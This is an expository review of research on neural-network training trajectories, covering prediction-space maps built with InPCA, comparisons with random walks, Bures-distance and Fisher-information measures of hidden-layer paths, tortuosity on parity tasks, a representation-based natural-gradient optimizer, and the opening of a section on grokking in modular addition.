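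$$d_{\text{traj}}(u,v) = \int_0^1 d_B\big(u(s),v(s)\big)\,ds .$$

Progress differs from accuracy. Every point on the geodesic after ignorance has zero training error, because the correct class is already more probable than the others. A network that is completely certain about every image can have progress 1 with up to 68 percent of its answers wrong. Few of the trained networks came near these extremes on the training images, and progress tracked training error closely ($R^2 = 0.95$).

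### A map with an axis that subtracts

To draw the paths, Mao and colleagues used a method that Quinn and colleagues had developed, intensive principal component analysis, or InPCA. Ordinary principal component analysis (PCA) finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud of points varies most. InPCA starts from the table $D$ of distances between all $m$ points and centres it:

$$W = -\tfrac12\,LDL, \qquad L = I - \tfrac1m \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

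The eigenvectors of $W$ are the axes of the map, and each eigenvalue measures how much its axis contributes. Bhattacharyya distances produce some negative eigenvalues, which would not occur if $D$ contained squared straight-line distances, since the method would then be ordinary PCA.

A case with one image and two classes shows why. Network A gives "cat" a probability of 99.9 percent, network C gives "dog" 99.9 percent, and network B gives each 50 percent. The distance from A to C is 2.76, but B is only 0.32 from each of them. InPCA treats these numbers as squared lengths. If A and C are at opposite ends of an axis with B halfway between them, B has a squared distance of 0.69 from each, more than twice the correct value. Moving B along another ordinary axis could only increase that distance. So InPCA moves B along an axis whose contribution is subtracted from the squared distance, which gives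 $0.69 - 0.37 = 0.32$.

The map reproduces every distance exactly when all its axes are used, but some axes subtract from the distance instead of adding to it, so two points can look far apart when the distance between them is close to zero. The second most important axis in the CIFAR-10 map is a subtracting one, and fully trained networks appear far from the truth even though their loss is tiny.

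A map with only the first $k$ axes loses some information. Mao and colleagues measure how much it keeps by the *explained stress*:

$$\chi_k = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i>k}\Lambda_i^2}{\sum_i \Lambda_i^2}},$$

where $\Lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of $W$ in order of magnitude.

### Thousands of networks on one map

The CIFAR-10 experiment covered six designs: a fully connected network, a plain convolutional network called AllCNN, a small and a large ResNet, ConvMixer (a convolutional network with very large filters) and a vision transformer, which applies the transformer architecture to patches of an image. The smallest had 0.3 million weights and the largest 43.9 million. Mao and colleagues also varied the following:

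- the optimizer: stochastic gradient descent with or without momentum, or Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight;
- the batch size, which is the number of images per update;
- weight decay, a penalty on large weights;
- augmentation, which here means random flips and crops of the training images;
- the random starting weights.

The larger experiment used 2,296 of the original 3,120 configurations, because the other runs failed for numerical reasons. With about 70 checkpoints per run, it produced 151,407 points. A smaller experiment trained two ResNets and a vision transformer on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and produced 792 points from 13 runs.

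| Predictions on | Dimensions of the space | Stress explained by 3 axes | By 50 axes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training images | 450,000 | 76% | 98% |
| CIFAR-10, test images | 90,000 | 63% | 95% |
| ImageNet, 50,000 training images | 49,950,000 | about 84% | 96% |

The paths in the map lie close together and all bend away from the geodesic. Mao and colleagues suggest that they bend because real networks fit easy images early and confusing ones late, whereas predictions along the geodesic improve at the same rate for all images.

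To test this reading, the researchers built a second map from only four points: ignorance, the truth, and the average predictions of networks at progress 0.2 and 0.8. The two averages represent the directions in which paths leave ignorance and approach the truth. Four points define only three axes, but with the stray networks left out, this map preserved the distances between the remaining networks about as well as the original did. This result supports the idea that the shared shape consists of a start, an end, and a common order of learning in between.

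Among networks that reached zero training error, architecture separated the paths most clearly. The convolutional designs, including both ResNets, formed one cluster, and the fully connected networks and vision transformers formed another. The optimizer and batch size had the next largest effect, while weight decay and augmentation made little difference within a cluster. The architectures were further apart on the test images, although networks of the same design still tended to make the same mistakes. Some networks moved far from the common surface, and late in training most of these were networks trained with Adam.

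Paths within a cluster ran in the same direction but did not coincide. They were typically about 0.1 apart at equal progress, and networks that differed only in their starting weights had a median distance of about 0.05 from their common average. These distances are small compared with the 1.15 between ignorance and the truth, partly because the Bhattacharyya distance shrinks small differences more than large ones. A distance of 0.1 allows an average angle of up to 25 degrees per image, and 0.05 allows up to 18 degrees, compared with 72 degrees between ignorance and the truth.

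The large ResNet followed nearly the same path as the small one but got further along it in the same number of updates, and the same happened on ImageNet. Mao and colleagues conclude that larger networks make the same kinds of predictions but learn faster. The speed advantage holds only per update, since each update of a larger network takes more computation.

Their most striking experiment changed the starting point. They gave the CIFAR-10 images random labels in three different ways, trained AllCNN networks to fit them, and then continued training with the correct labels. The geodesic from random labels to the truth stays at least 0.83 from ignorance, but the networks came to within 0.1 to 0.5 of ignorance and joined the usual paths from various sides. By the time their average progress reached 0.27, typically within three passes through the data, most were less than 0.15 from networks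 that had started normally. A distance of 0.15 is a fairly loose threshold, since it allows an average angle of up to 31 degrees, and the experiment used only one architecture and one optimizer. But the networks had started far from ignorance, so a common starting point can't explain why their paths merged.

### Could a random walk look the same?

A path can look low-dimensional without having any structure at all. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a walk made of independent random steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps. Almost every step is perpendicular to all the others, so the walk keeps moving into new dimensions. Yet they proved that for long walks, the $k$-th principal component holds a share of

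$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2k^2}$$

of the variance. The first component gets 61 percent, the second 15 and the third 7, for a total of 83 percent.

This happens because each position is the sum of all the steps before it. Positions close in time share most of their steps, and the slow drift from the start of the walk to its end is much larger than any quick fluctuation. Along the $k$-th component, the position after $t$ of $n$ steps is proportional to $\cos(\pi kt/n)$. A plot of the first two components is therefore a smooth parabola, which is easy to mistake for a well-defined route.

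Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared this with the weights of a ResNet trained on ImageNet. The first component was stronger, but the variances otherwise generally matched those of a random walk. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (2026) cites both this comparison and the prediction-space study when it argues for describing training in a few dimensions. The random-walk result is better read as a reason to distrust such descriptions when they are based on a single training run.

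The 76 percent might be the same artefact. Explained stress differs from explained variance, but this alone doesn't rule it out. Explained stress squares the eigenvalues, which favours the large ones, so a single random walk, whose spectrum falls as $1/k^2$, would score 92 percent on three axes and look even more low-dimensional than the 2,296 networks do.

The number of runs matters because a random walk's principal components come from its own steps, so a second, independent walk has different ones. If 2,296 independent walks start from the same point, the first three components of the combined data account for only about 0.1 percent of the variance. Mao and colleagues also applied ordinary PCA to the raw probabilities of all their networks, and three components accounted for 91 percent of the variance, far more than independent random walks could produce.

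In weight space, however, the networks do behave like independent walks. Mao and colleagues pooled the weights of networks that differed only in their random start, and the variance explained by the first few components fell in proportion to the number of starts.

A fairer comparison would give the random paths the same endpoints as the real ones. Even if every network took its own random path from ignorance to the truth, the map would still have one strong shared axis between those two points. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein note that a constant drift similarly dominates the first component of a random walk. Mao and colleagues don't make this comparison, so it is unclear how much of the 76 percent comes from the endpoints alone. The better evidence for a shared route is the bend the paths share and the distances between paths at equal progress, which are measured without any projection.

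Weights and predictions also move differently during the training of language models. Kishino, Takase and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, described each checkpoint of the Pythia models, a public family of language models, by the log-probabilities it assigns to 10,000 texts. They measured how far the models moved between training steps 120,000 and 130,000. In weight space, the squared distance from the first of these checkpoints grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps, as it does for a random walk. In the space of log-probabilities, it grew with about the 0.2 power of the number of steps, so ten times as many steps multiplied the squared distance by only about 1.6.

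Kishino and colleagues suggest that this happens because many settings of the weights produce the same output. Another possibility is that the predictions fluctuate around a nearly constant average. The squared distance would then jump at the first step and hardly grow after that, which would also give a small exponent. In either case, the weights can follow a random walk without the predictions following one.

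### Why the predictions share axes

Mao and colleagues (2023) suspected that the low dimensionality came from both the structure of typical data and the common start near ignorance. They tested both causes with artificial datasets, some with about equal variance in all directions and others with variance that fell off exponentially from one direction to the next. When the networks started near ignorance, ten axes explained at least 87 percent of the stress for both kinds of data, so a common start was enough to produce low dimensionality even without special structure in the inputs. The structure mattered more when networks started from distant points. Their paths soon converged when the variance fell off exponentially, but remained more clearly separated when it was even.

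Mao, Griniasty and colleagues (2025), in *An Analytical Characterization of Sloppiness in Neural Networks*, then worked out the mathematics for linear models, which predict a number as a weighted sum of the inputs. Let $X$ contain the $n$ training inputs as rows, and let $r_t$ be the list of prediction errors after $t$ steps of gradient descent with step size $\alpha$. Then

$$r_{t+1} = (I-\alpha K)\,r_t, \qquad K = \tfrac1n XX^\top .$$

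$K$ is the Gram matrix of the inputs divided by $n$. Every step multiplies the error along the $i$-th eigenvector of $K$ by $1-\alpha\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the eigenvalue. These eigenvectors depend only on the data, so networks with different starting weights reduce their errors along the same axes and at the same rates, unlike independent random walks, which have no such common axes.

Mao and colleagues call data *sloppy* when the eigenvalues fall off geometrically, as in $\lambda_i = e^{-c(i-1)}$. The term comes from systems biology, where some models fit measurements equally well even when many of their parameters change by orders of magnitude. The eigenvalues fall off in roughly this way for the pixels of CIFAR-10, numerical encodings of Wikipedia text and recordings of birds.

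The decay rate $c$ determines how many directions take part in training. For $c = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the error along the first direction halves at every step. The error along the tenth takes about 124 steps to halve, and the error along the twentieth about 18,500. After 1,000 steps, a network has almost finished learning the first ten directions and has barely begun on the twentieth. The spread from different starting weights covers roughly $\ln(2\alpha T)/c$ directions after $T$ steps, or about 14 after 1,000 steps. Training ten times as long adds only about five more.

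The third factor besides the data and the training time is the size of the initial weights. If the true weights that generated the targets $y$ have standard deviation $\sigma_*$ and the initial weights have $\sigma_w$, the covariance matrix of all points on all training paths is

$$P(T) = \frac1T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(I-\alpha K)^t\,\big(\sigma_w^2K + yy^\top\big)\,(I-\alpha K)^t \;-\; P_2(T),$$

where $P_2(T)$ comes from subtracting the mean and has a single nonzero eigenvalue. The part with $yy^\top$ is the same for every run because all runs have the same targets. The part with $\sigma_w^2K$ comes from the differences between starting weights. When the initial weights are small compared with the true ones, the targets determine the largest eigenvalues and the networks follow almost the same path. For ratios $\sigma_*/\sigma_w$ above about 9, there is a broad range of decay rates and training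 times for which fewer than three dimensions hold 95 percent of the variance.

Mao and colleagues argue from this that the task is responsible for the low dimensionality, because deep networks are flexible enough to fit almost anything. But in their own calculations, paths that start from small weights are low-dimensional for most decay rates, sloppy or not. By their account, most of the 2023 experiments combined sloppy data with small initial weights, so those experiments can't show which mattered more.

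Extending the result to deep networks requires a further assumption, because $K$ stays fixed in a linear model, while the corresponding matrix in a deep network changes as the hidden layers change. To test whether the resemblance holds in practice, Mao and colleagues trained linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, some on raw pixels and some on the output of fixed, hand-designed filters. These classifiers never fit the training images perfectly, but their paths covered a surface similar to that of the deep networks. A map built only from the linear classifiers preserved the distances in the combined collection almost as well as a map built from all the models, though it did somewhat worse for the deep networks alone.

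### The same predictions from different features

A linear classifier on raw pixels has no hidden layer, so it cannot develop a unit that responds to fur or wheels. If its predictions still move along much the same surface as a deep network's, being on that surface is not evidence that a network has learned any particular feature. Finer differences between architectures may be more informative, but a distance between two sets of probabilities does not identify the features that caused it.

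Following the shared path on the training images doesn't determine what a network will predict for other inputs. Networks that had first learned random labels joined the usual paths on the training images and followed them to the correct labels. On the test images, they came close to the normally trained networks for a while, then moved away and ended with a higher error.

Hidden layers have even more freedom. Trained networks can differ internally while their outputs agree. Suppose a network has to name the size of the square in each of the four pictures from the beginning. A layer with one unit for size gives the same probabilities as a layer with a second unit for colour, if the output gives colour no weight. During training, the network could gain or lose the colour unit without moving in prediction space, but the layer would move 45 degrees in Angular CKA. Detecting this change requires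 measuring the path in the hidden layer itself.

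## Training paths measured in a hidden layer

An early way to follow a hidden layer through training was to compare it at every checkpoint with its final form. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, did this with a measure that treats a layer as the space spanned by the columns of its activation matrix. They keep only the directions that account for 99 percent of a layer's variance, because many of the low-variance directions are mostly noise. They then find the pairs of directions, one from each layer, that correlate most strongly, and average the correlations. All the directions they keep count equally, regardless of how much variance each explains.

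In a convolutional network and a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the layers nearest the input settled first, though the very top layers did not follow this pattern. Raghu and colleagues used this finding to develop Freeze Training, which stops updating the lower layers one after another at regular intervals. The method saved computation and appeared to improve accuracy on new images.

Layers in language models settle in a similar order, but there is less agreement about when. Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, measured the CKA between each checkpoint and the last one for Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. Earlier layers approached their final activations faster at every model size. After 20 percent of training, the average CKA was 0.7 to 0.8 in the largest model and about 0.5 in the two smallest. A CKA of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of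 37 degrees, so even the largest model had not clearly settled by then. *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)* (2025) tested three of the smaller models with a measure that summarizes a layer by a dictionary of some of its own activations, from which its other activations can be approximately rebuilt. By that measure, only the first two layers reached their final state before training ended.

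A layer's similarity to its final checkpoint doesn't determine the path it took during training. The layer could stay 60 degrees from its final representation for half of training, either standing still or moving a long way around it. Telling these cases apart requires adding up the distances between successive checkpoints.

### The cloud of activations as one point

In *The Information Geometry of Representation Formation*, a preprint from October 2026, Sanjukta Krishnagopal does this for single hidden layers. Let $X_c$ be the activation matrix with each unit's mean subtracted. The state of the layer at a checkpoint is

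$$\rho = \frac{X_c^\top X_c}{\operatorname{Tr}(X_c^\top X_c)},$$

a table with one row and one column per unit, whereas the Gram matrix behind CKA has one per input. The diagonal entry for a unit is its share of the layer's total variance, and the other entries record how pairs of units vary together. The trace $\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of the diagonal, so the shares add up to 1. If one pictures the activations for all inputs as a cloud of points, $\rho$ describes the widths and orientation of the cloud but not its position or overall size.

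The distance between two such states is the Bures distance,

$$d_B(\rho,\sigma) = \sqrt{2-2\,\omega(\rho,\sigma)}, \qquad \omega(\rho,\sigma) = \operatorname{Tr}\sqrt{\sqrt\rho\,\sigma\sqrt\rho}\,.$$

When both tables are diagonal, with variance shares $p_i$ and $q_i$, the overlap $\omega$ is just $\sum_i\sqrt{p_iq_i}$. The same formula gave the overlap between two networks' probabilities in prediction space. The distance is 0 for identical states and $\sqrt2$ for clouds that extend in entirely different directions. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, point out a more physical interpretation. Take two Gaussian clouds with the given covariances and move the points of one until it matches the other. The Bures distance is the root of the average squared distance the points have to travel under the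 best plan. (Physicists use the same distance for quantum states, which are also positive semidefinite matrices with trace 1. Nothing about the networks is quantum.)

Krishnagopal uses this distance to compute the tortuosity of a layer's training path. With closely spaced checkpoints, even the most direct path can have a tortuosity slightly above 1. This is because the overlap is the cosine of an angle and $d_B$ is the straight chord across that angle, while a path through normalized states has to follow the arc. For example, a chord of $\sqrt2$ spans an arc of $\pi/2$, which is 11 percent longer.

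### Two changes on which the distances disagree

Krishnagopal applies the Bures distance to tables of units, while Harvey and her co-authors mostly applied it to tables of inputs. The difference is easy to overlook because the formula is the same. In the earlier example of the four pictures of squares, unit $a$ encodes size and $c$ encodes the combination of size and colour.

| Change in the layer | Angular CKA | Bures distance between covariance states |
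|---|---|---|
| The only active unit switches from $a$ to $c$ | 90° | 0 |
| Feature $a$ passes from unit 1 to unit 2 | 0° | $\sqrt2$ |

In the first row, the unit has all of the layer's variance before and after the switch, so its share stays at 1 and $\rho$ doesn't move. But the unit now encodes something completely different, and the distance based on similarities between pictures is at its maximum. In the second row, the variance shares go from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, which is the largest possible move. Every pair of pictures is as similar as before, so the similarity-based distance is zero, and the next layer could compensate by swapping two weights.

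The first row matters more for the meaning of learned features. A covariance state does not record which input produced which activations. If the pictures of cats and trucks swapped activations, $\rho$ would be the same. The guarantee that Krishnagopal proves for small Bures distances has the same limit. If two states are 0.1 apart, the share of variance along any direction differs by at most 0.2, but Krishnagopal notes that this guarantee does not extend to labels or accuracy.

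The second row means that tortuosity can include movement that has no functional importance. Krishnagopal checked that rotating the units leaves every path statistic unchanged, but only for a single rotation applied at every checkpoint. If the cloud turns during training, the path gets longer. One may want to measure this turning, but it is unclear how much of a measured path consists of turning that the next layer could undo. Computing the angular shape distance along the same checkpoints would separate that turning from the rest of the movement.

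### Which input factors move the layer

Bures distance also has a local form that says how far the state moves when the inputs change slightly. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_q$ be controlled changes to the inputs, such as the position or size of an object, applied to all inputs together. For small changes,

$$d_B^2\big(\rho(\phi),\rho(\phi+d\phi)\big) \approx \tfrac14\, d\phi^\top F\, d\phi .$$

The matrix $F$ is the quantum Fisher information, or QFI. *Fisher Information in Noisy Intermediate-Scale Quantum Applications* (2021) describes it as proportional to the second derivatives of the Bures fidelity, the square of $\omega$. If $\lambda_i$ and $v_i$ are the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $\rho$, and $\partial_a\rho$ is the rate at which the state changes with factor $a$, then

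$$F_{ab} = 2\sum_{i,j}\frac{(v_i^\top\,\partial_a\rho\,v_j)(v_j^\top\,\partial_b\rho\,v_i)}{\lambda_i+\lambda_j},$$

where the sum leaves out pairs with $\lambda_i+\lambda_j=0$.

The denominator gives extra weight to directions with little variance. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated units with variance shares $p$ and $1-p$, and a change in the inputs shifts some variance from one to the other. The QFI for that shift is $1/p + 1/(1-p)$, which is 4 when the units are equally strong and 101 when one of them holds 99 percent of the variance. The same small shift moves the state five times as far in the second case. Bures distance is therefore better than Angular CKA at detecting a feature that has only begun to emerge. If a new colour unit is a tenth as strong as the existing size unit, it moves the state by 0.10 in Bures distance, or 7 percent of the maximum, but by only 0.6 degrees out of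 a possible 90 in Angular CKA.

Krishnagopal's first experiment used inputs of eight random numbers. The signs of the first two determine which of four classes an input belongs to, and the other six are irrelevant. A small fully connected network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 units learned the task. To estimate the QFI for one of these factors, Krishnagopal scaled that number slightly up and slightly down in all test inputs, ran the network on both versions, and compared the two covariance states. The statistic of interest is the share of total sensitivity that falls on the two relevant factors, which equals $(F_{11}+F_{22})/\operatorname{Tr}F$.

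Training raised this share from 0.220, close to the 0.25 expected if all eight factors mattered equally, to 0.931. The first hidden layer reached only 0.63, so most of the concentration on relevant factors happened deeper in the network. A simpler score, which measures how much the activations themselves change, reached 0.841 after training, so the covariance state adds something, but much of the effect is visible without Bures geometry. A third score, based on how the loss responds, reached 0.997, but it requires the labels.

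Scaling a number never changes its sign, so a layer that responded only to the signs would have no sensitivity to the relevant factors in this test, even if it had learned the task perfectly. The measure works here because the network's units respond smoothly, and values near zero produce weaker activations than values far from it.

The second experiment is more convincing because it changes only the prediction task and keeps the images and training budget the same. It uses dSprites, a collection of computer-drawn shapes with known size, rotation and position. Krishnagopal trained the same network design on images of a heart to predict either its size, its horizontal position or its vertical position. The QFI share of the predicted factor was 1.000, 0.724 and 0.728 respectively, and in every task it was larger than the share of any other factor. The task must therefore be responsible for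 the difference.

This part of the preprint bears most directly on what a layer has learned, but it requires a list of candidate factors and a way to vary each separately. If a network relied on a property missing from the list, the QFI would not reveal it. Krishnagopal also stresses that QFI measures sensitivity to a factor, which doesn't establish that the network uses that factor to reach its answer.

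### Parity and the length of the route

Krishnagopal's central question was whether the whole training path becomes less direct when a task requires combining more factors. In the first set of tasks, the network received ten random numbers and had to output the signs of the first one, two, three or four. Average tortuosity rose from 1.261 with one sign to 2.049 with four. Keeping only every twentieth checkpoint lowered all the values, to between 1.094 and 1.713, but did not change their order.

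These tasks don't require a network to combine the signs, since it can determine each one separately. The number of classes also grows with the number of signs, from 2 to 16. Parity avoids both problems. The network has to determine whether an odd or even number of the first $k$ inputs are positive, so there are always two classes, and any $k-1$ of the signs are no help without the remaining one.

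Krishnagopal stopped the parity runs when accuracy on held-out data first reached 75 percent. In a second version, all runs continued for 300 updates. The third row of the table is a baseline explained below.

| Factors in the parity | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average updates to reach 75% accuracy | 1.9 | 22.7 | 31.9 | 175.3 |
| Tortuosity at 75% accuracy | 1.014 | 1.723 | 1.872 | 4.177 |
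| Tortuosity of a random walk with that many steps | 1.4 | 4.8 | 5.6 | 13.2 |
| Tortuosity after 20 updates | 1.178 | 1.711 | 1.804 | 1.970 |
| Tortuosity after 300 updates | 1.270 | 2.878 | 3.152 | 5.142 |

The tortuosity of 1.014 for a single factor is close to meaningless because these runs stopped after about two updates on average. A one-step path always has a tortuosity of exactly 1, and a two-step path can change direction only once. The comparison at equal accuracy is therefore between a path of about two steps and one of 175.

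A path can become more tortuous just by lasting longer. Suppose a layer takes $T$ steps of equal length $s$ in random directions. Such steps are almost perpendicular in a high-dimensional space, so by Pythagoras the displacement is about $s\sqrt T$. The path length is $sT$, so the tortuosity is about $\sqrt T$. The measured paths are much more direct, with tortuosity at 75 percent accuracy equal to 36, 33 and 32 percent of the random-walk value for two, three and four factors. Since these percentages are similar, tortuosity grows nearly as fast as it would in a random walk. The equal-accuracy comparison alone therefore cannot rule out that harder tasks have more tortuous paths simply because they take longer.

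The runs of equal length rule out duration as the only explanation. Tortuosity rose with the number of factors at all six training lengths that Krishnagopal tested, from 20 to 300 updates, and the slope was clearly positive across the ten random seeds each time. If only duration mattered, the four values in each of the last two rows of the table would be equal. Krishnagopal acknowledges in the preprint that these runs have a different weakness, which is that they don't compare networks of equal accuracy.

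### What else could make the path wind

Krishnagopal suggests that harder tasks make the path less direct because they require more construction or reorganization of intermediate features. The values after 20 updates do not fit this explanation easily. The networks with four factors needed 175 updates on average to reach 75 percent accuracy, so most of them had probably learned little of the parity by update 20. Their tortuosity was already 1.970, compared with 1.178 for one factor. The finished computation is therefore unlikely to have made the path wind at that stage, although a search for one could have.

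A weak learning signal might have the same effect. Suppose the random walk also has a steady drift, as in the comparison by Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, so that every step has a part of length $d$ in a fixed direction and a random part of length $r$. With $q=r/d$, the tortuosity after $T$ steps is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+q^2}{1+q^2/T}}\,.$$

After 300 steps, this gives the measured values of 1.270 for $q\approx0.8$ and 5.142 for $q\approx5.3$. A weaker steady part of the movement in the harder task would be enough to explain the difference, even if no features formed and dissolved along the way.

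There is some reason to expect this. The networks trained on the full dataset at every update, so there was no sampling noise, but Krishnagopal used Adam, whose adaptive step sizes can turn even a faint gradient that keeps changing direction into sizeable steps. However, the simple formula does not fit the whole course of training. With $q=5.3$ it predicts a tortuosity of about 3.5 after 20 updates, but the networks' tortuosity was 1.970. Their paths began fairly direct and became more winding, so the balance between drift and random movement would at least have to change during training.

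No two states can be more than $\sqrt2$ apart, so a layer that keeps moving eventually adds length to its path without adding displacement. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found something similar for a random walk in a quadratic valley. In high dimensions, the walk eventually stays at a fixed distance from the minimum but keeps moving. From then on, its tortuosity grows in proportion to $T$, which is faster than $\sqrt T$. In the parity runs with 300 updates, path length rose from 1.600 for one factor to 4.587 for four, while displacement fell from 1.259 to 0.893. On a logarithmic scale, the longer path accounts for about three quarters of the rise in tortuosity, and the smaller displacement for the rest.

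Krishnagopal also repeated the measurements with other distances. One has the form $\sqrt{1-\mathrm{CKA}}$, but the appendix says it was computed from the same states as the Bures distance, which are covariance matrices of the units rather than Gram matrices of the inputs. (Another passage loosely calls them "normalized Gram matrices".) Applied to covariance states, the formula gives a distance of 0 when a unit switches from $a$ to $c$, and its maximum of 1 when $a$ passes from one unit to another, as the Bures distance does. The average order of the tasks therefore stays the same under a different formula. All ten seeds had the full order with Bures distance, nine with this one, and eight with the plain Frobenius distance. Angular CKA remains untested, but computing it would require only the activations that produced the states.

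### From random numbers to images

The same pattern appeared in small residual convolutional networks, where Krishnagopal followed a layer of 32 units. On dSprites, the networks had to combine up to three yes-or-no properties, which were whether the shape was in one half of the image horizontally, in one half vertically, and in one half of the size range. Tortuosity rose from 3.01 for one property to 4.93 for two and 7.13 for three, and the order was the same for all ten seeds. Every network trained for 35 passes through the data, so duration does not explain the increase, but accuracy fell from 98 percent on the easiest task to 89 percent on the hardest.

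With three properties, the networks had a higher tortuosity than the 5.9 of a free random walk of 35 equal steps. A plausible reason is that the space is bounded, since their displacement of 1.19 was not far from the ceiling of $\sqrt2$. The measured layers spent a good part of training moving among states that were about equally far from the start.

For the test on natural images, Krishnagopal placed three CIFAR-10 photographs side by side. The network had to classify the first as an animal or a vehicle, or give the parity of the first two or of all three. Tortuosity rose from 1.544 for one photograph to 4.413 for two and 8.127 for three. These networks were compared at the checkpoint closest to 70 percent accuracy, so the problem of duration arises again. In the fourth of the five seeds, the path for the single-photograph task had a length and displacement of 1.277, giving a tortuosity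 of 1.000, as any path with a single step must have. The preprint reports no run of equal duration for these images.

The average for three photographs also depends heavily on that fourth seed, whose tortuosity of 13.9 is about twice the median of 6.9. In the fifth seed, going from two photographs to three raised tortuosity only from 4.0 to 4.4. The order was the same in all five seeds, so the direction of the effect is probably right, but the size of the increase is uncertain. An easy improvement would be to compute every path from the same number of evenly spaced checkpoints, however long the run.

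### Predicting how much a layer will move later

To test whether it matters that one network took a longer path than another that learned the same task equally well, Krishnagopal trained 30 new sets of networks, 120 networks in all, on the four sign tasks for 180 passes through the data. Krishnagopal then measured two kinds of stability: how far the state moved during 30 more passes, and how far it moved after adding random changes to the trained weights, each 2 percent as large as the weights themselves.

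Among networks trained on the same task, those with higher tortuosity were less stable. An increase of one standard deviation in tortuosity was associated with 0.87 standard deviations more drift in further training and 0.51 standard deviations more sensitivity to changes in the weights. Shuffling the tortuosities among the seeds rarely produced associations this strong ($p=0.0015$ and $p=0.0010$). The displacement from the start of training to the end did not predict drift or sensitivity.

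Krishnagopal concludes that the history of a representation contains information that its endpoints do not. This is true of the displacement, but displacement is a single number, and the final weights contain far more information. Sensitivity to random changes is by definition determined by the final weights, the test inputs and the random draws, so the history could add nothing to a complete description of these. Further drift is almost as constrained, because with full-batch training the final weights, Adam's running averages and the data determine every later step.

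The result supports a more modest and possibly useful claim, that tortuosity conveniently summarizes something the final weights also determine but that may be hard to read from them. For the drift result, a likely candidate is the layer's speed at the end of training. A layer that is still moving quickly at the end of the 180 passes has been adding to its path length, and it will probably keep moving during the next 30. Krishnagopal controls only for the task. Testing whether the earlier part of the route matters would also require controlling for the final loss and the distance covered in the last few passes.

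### An optimizer that limits movement

Krishnagopal also tried to make the path more direct. Ordinary gradient descent measures the size of an update by how much the weights change. Natural-gradient methods measure it by how much the update changes something else, usually the network's predictions. Krishnagopal's version, called RepNG, uses the movement of the hidden layer. For weights $\alpha$, loss $\mathcal L$ and step size $\gamma$, the update is

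$$\Delta\alpha = -\gamma\,(G+\beta I)^{-1}\nabla_\alpha\mathcal L ,$$

where $G$ is the QFI for small changes in the weights and $\beta$ is a small constant that keeps the inverse stable. Suppose two weights would reduce the loss equally fast, but changing one of them moves the layer's state three times as far. Its entry in $G$ is then nine times as large, and if the other entries and $\beta$ are negligible, RepNG moves that weight only a ninth as much. Krishnagopal proves that this direction reduces the loss fastest, to first order, for a given budget of movement. The proof covers one small step and does not guarantee a short path overall.

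Estimating the matrix $G$ takes a lot of computation, so the test was tiny. The network had fewer than 300 weights, and all optimizers could move only within the same random 24-dimensional subspace of weight space. The task was to determine the signs of two numbers, and runs stopped at 72 percent accuracy. The results are averages over 30 seeds.

| | RepNG | Natural gradient on predictions | Gradient descent | Adam |
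|---|---|---|---|---|
| Updates | 65.8 | 31.7 | 62.3 | 47.3 |
| Path length | 1.207 | 1.426 | 1.549 | 1.945 |
| Displacement | 0.636 | 0.717 | 0.748 | 0.736 |
| Tortuosity | 1.895 | 1.987 | 2.084 | 2.663 |

RepNG lowered tortuosity by 29 percent compared with Adam, although it needed more updates. Random walks tend to become more tortuous with more updates, so the difference in run length doesn't explain RepNG's lower tortuosity. Its advantage over plain gradient descent was small ($p=0.026$), and its difference from the natural gradient on predictions could be chance ($p=0.32$). In a separate test where each method made 120 updates with the same cap on update size, RepNG had a clearly lower tortuosity than the natural gradient on predictions (2.506 against 3.520).

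Much of the 29 percent reduction may therefore reflect how winding Adam's paths are. Adam's step size could be part of the reason. Its first update changes each of the 24 coordinates by about 0.08, which makes a step of length 0.39 and exceeds the limit of 0.35 that Krishnagopal set for all methods. The advantage over Adam also shrank in larger subspaces, to 19 percent with 36 dimensions and 17 percent with 48. Three sizes are too few to extrapolate from, but they give no reason to expect a 29 percent reduction in a network of ordinary size.

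RepNG would be more valuable for testing the stability result. If a winding path makes a layer less stable, networks trained with RepNG should drift less afterwards than networks trained with Adam to the same accuracy. If tortuosity is only a sign of some other property of the final weights, straightening the path might not affect the drift. Krishnagopal measured stability in one set of networks and altered the path in another, and doesn't report the later drift of the networks trained with RepNG.

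## A network whose algorithm is known: modular addition

Krishnagopal measured how far a layer moved while it learned parity, but did not identify the procedure the trained layer used. Researchers have identified the procedure that trained networks use for one small task, addition modulo $p$, where counting starts again at 0 after $p-1$. On a 12-hour clock, for example, three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, so $10+3=1$ modulo 12. The network receives two numbers $a$ and $b$ and has to pick their sum modulo $p$ from $p$ candidates. In most experiments $p$ is a prime such as 59 or 113.

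Small networks trained on this task often show *grokking*, which Power and colleagues first described in 2022. A network soon answers all its training examples correctly but fails on new ones until much later in training. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer on 30 percent of the 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113. It fitted the training pairs quickly, but its accuracy on the other pairs approached 100 percent only after about 10,000 updates. Training accuracy can't show what changed in between, because it was already perfect.

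### From disorder to a circle

Such a network stores a vector for each number, called its embedding, which starts out random and changes during training. In *Towards Understanding Grokking*, Liu, Kitouni and colleagues (2022) plotted the two main directions of variation among the embeddings of a transformer trained modulo 53. The plot showed no structure while the network had only memorized its training pairs, but the 53 embeddings lay on a circle by the time it answered new pairs perfectly. Their effective rank, which counts the directions that carry their variance, rose until the network generalized and then fell sharply.

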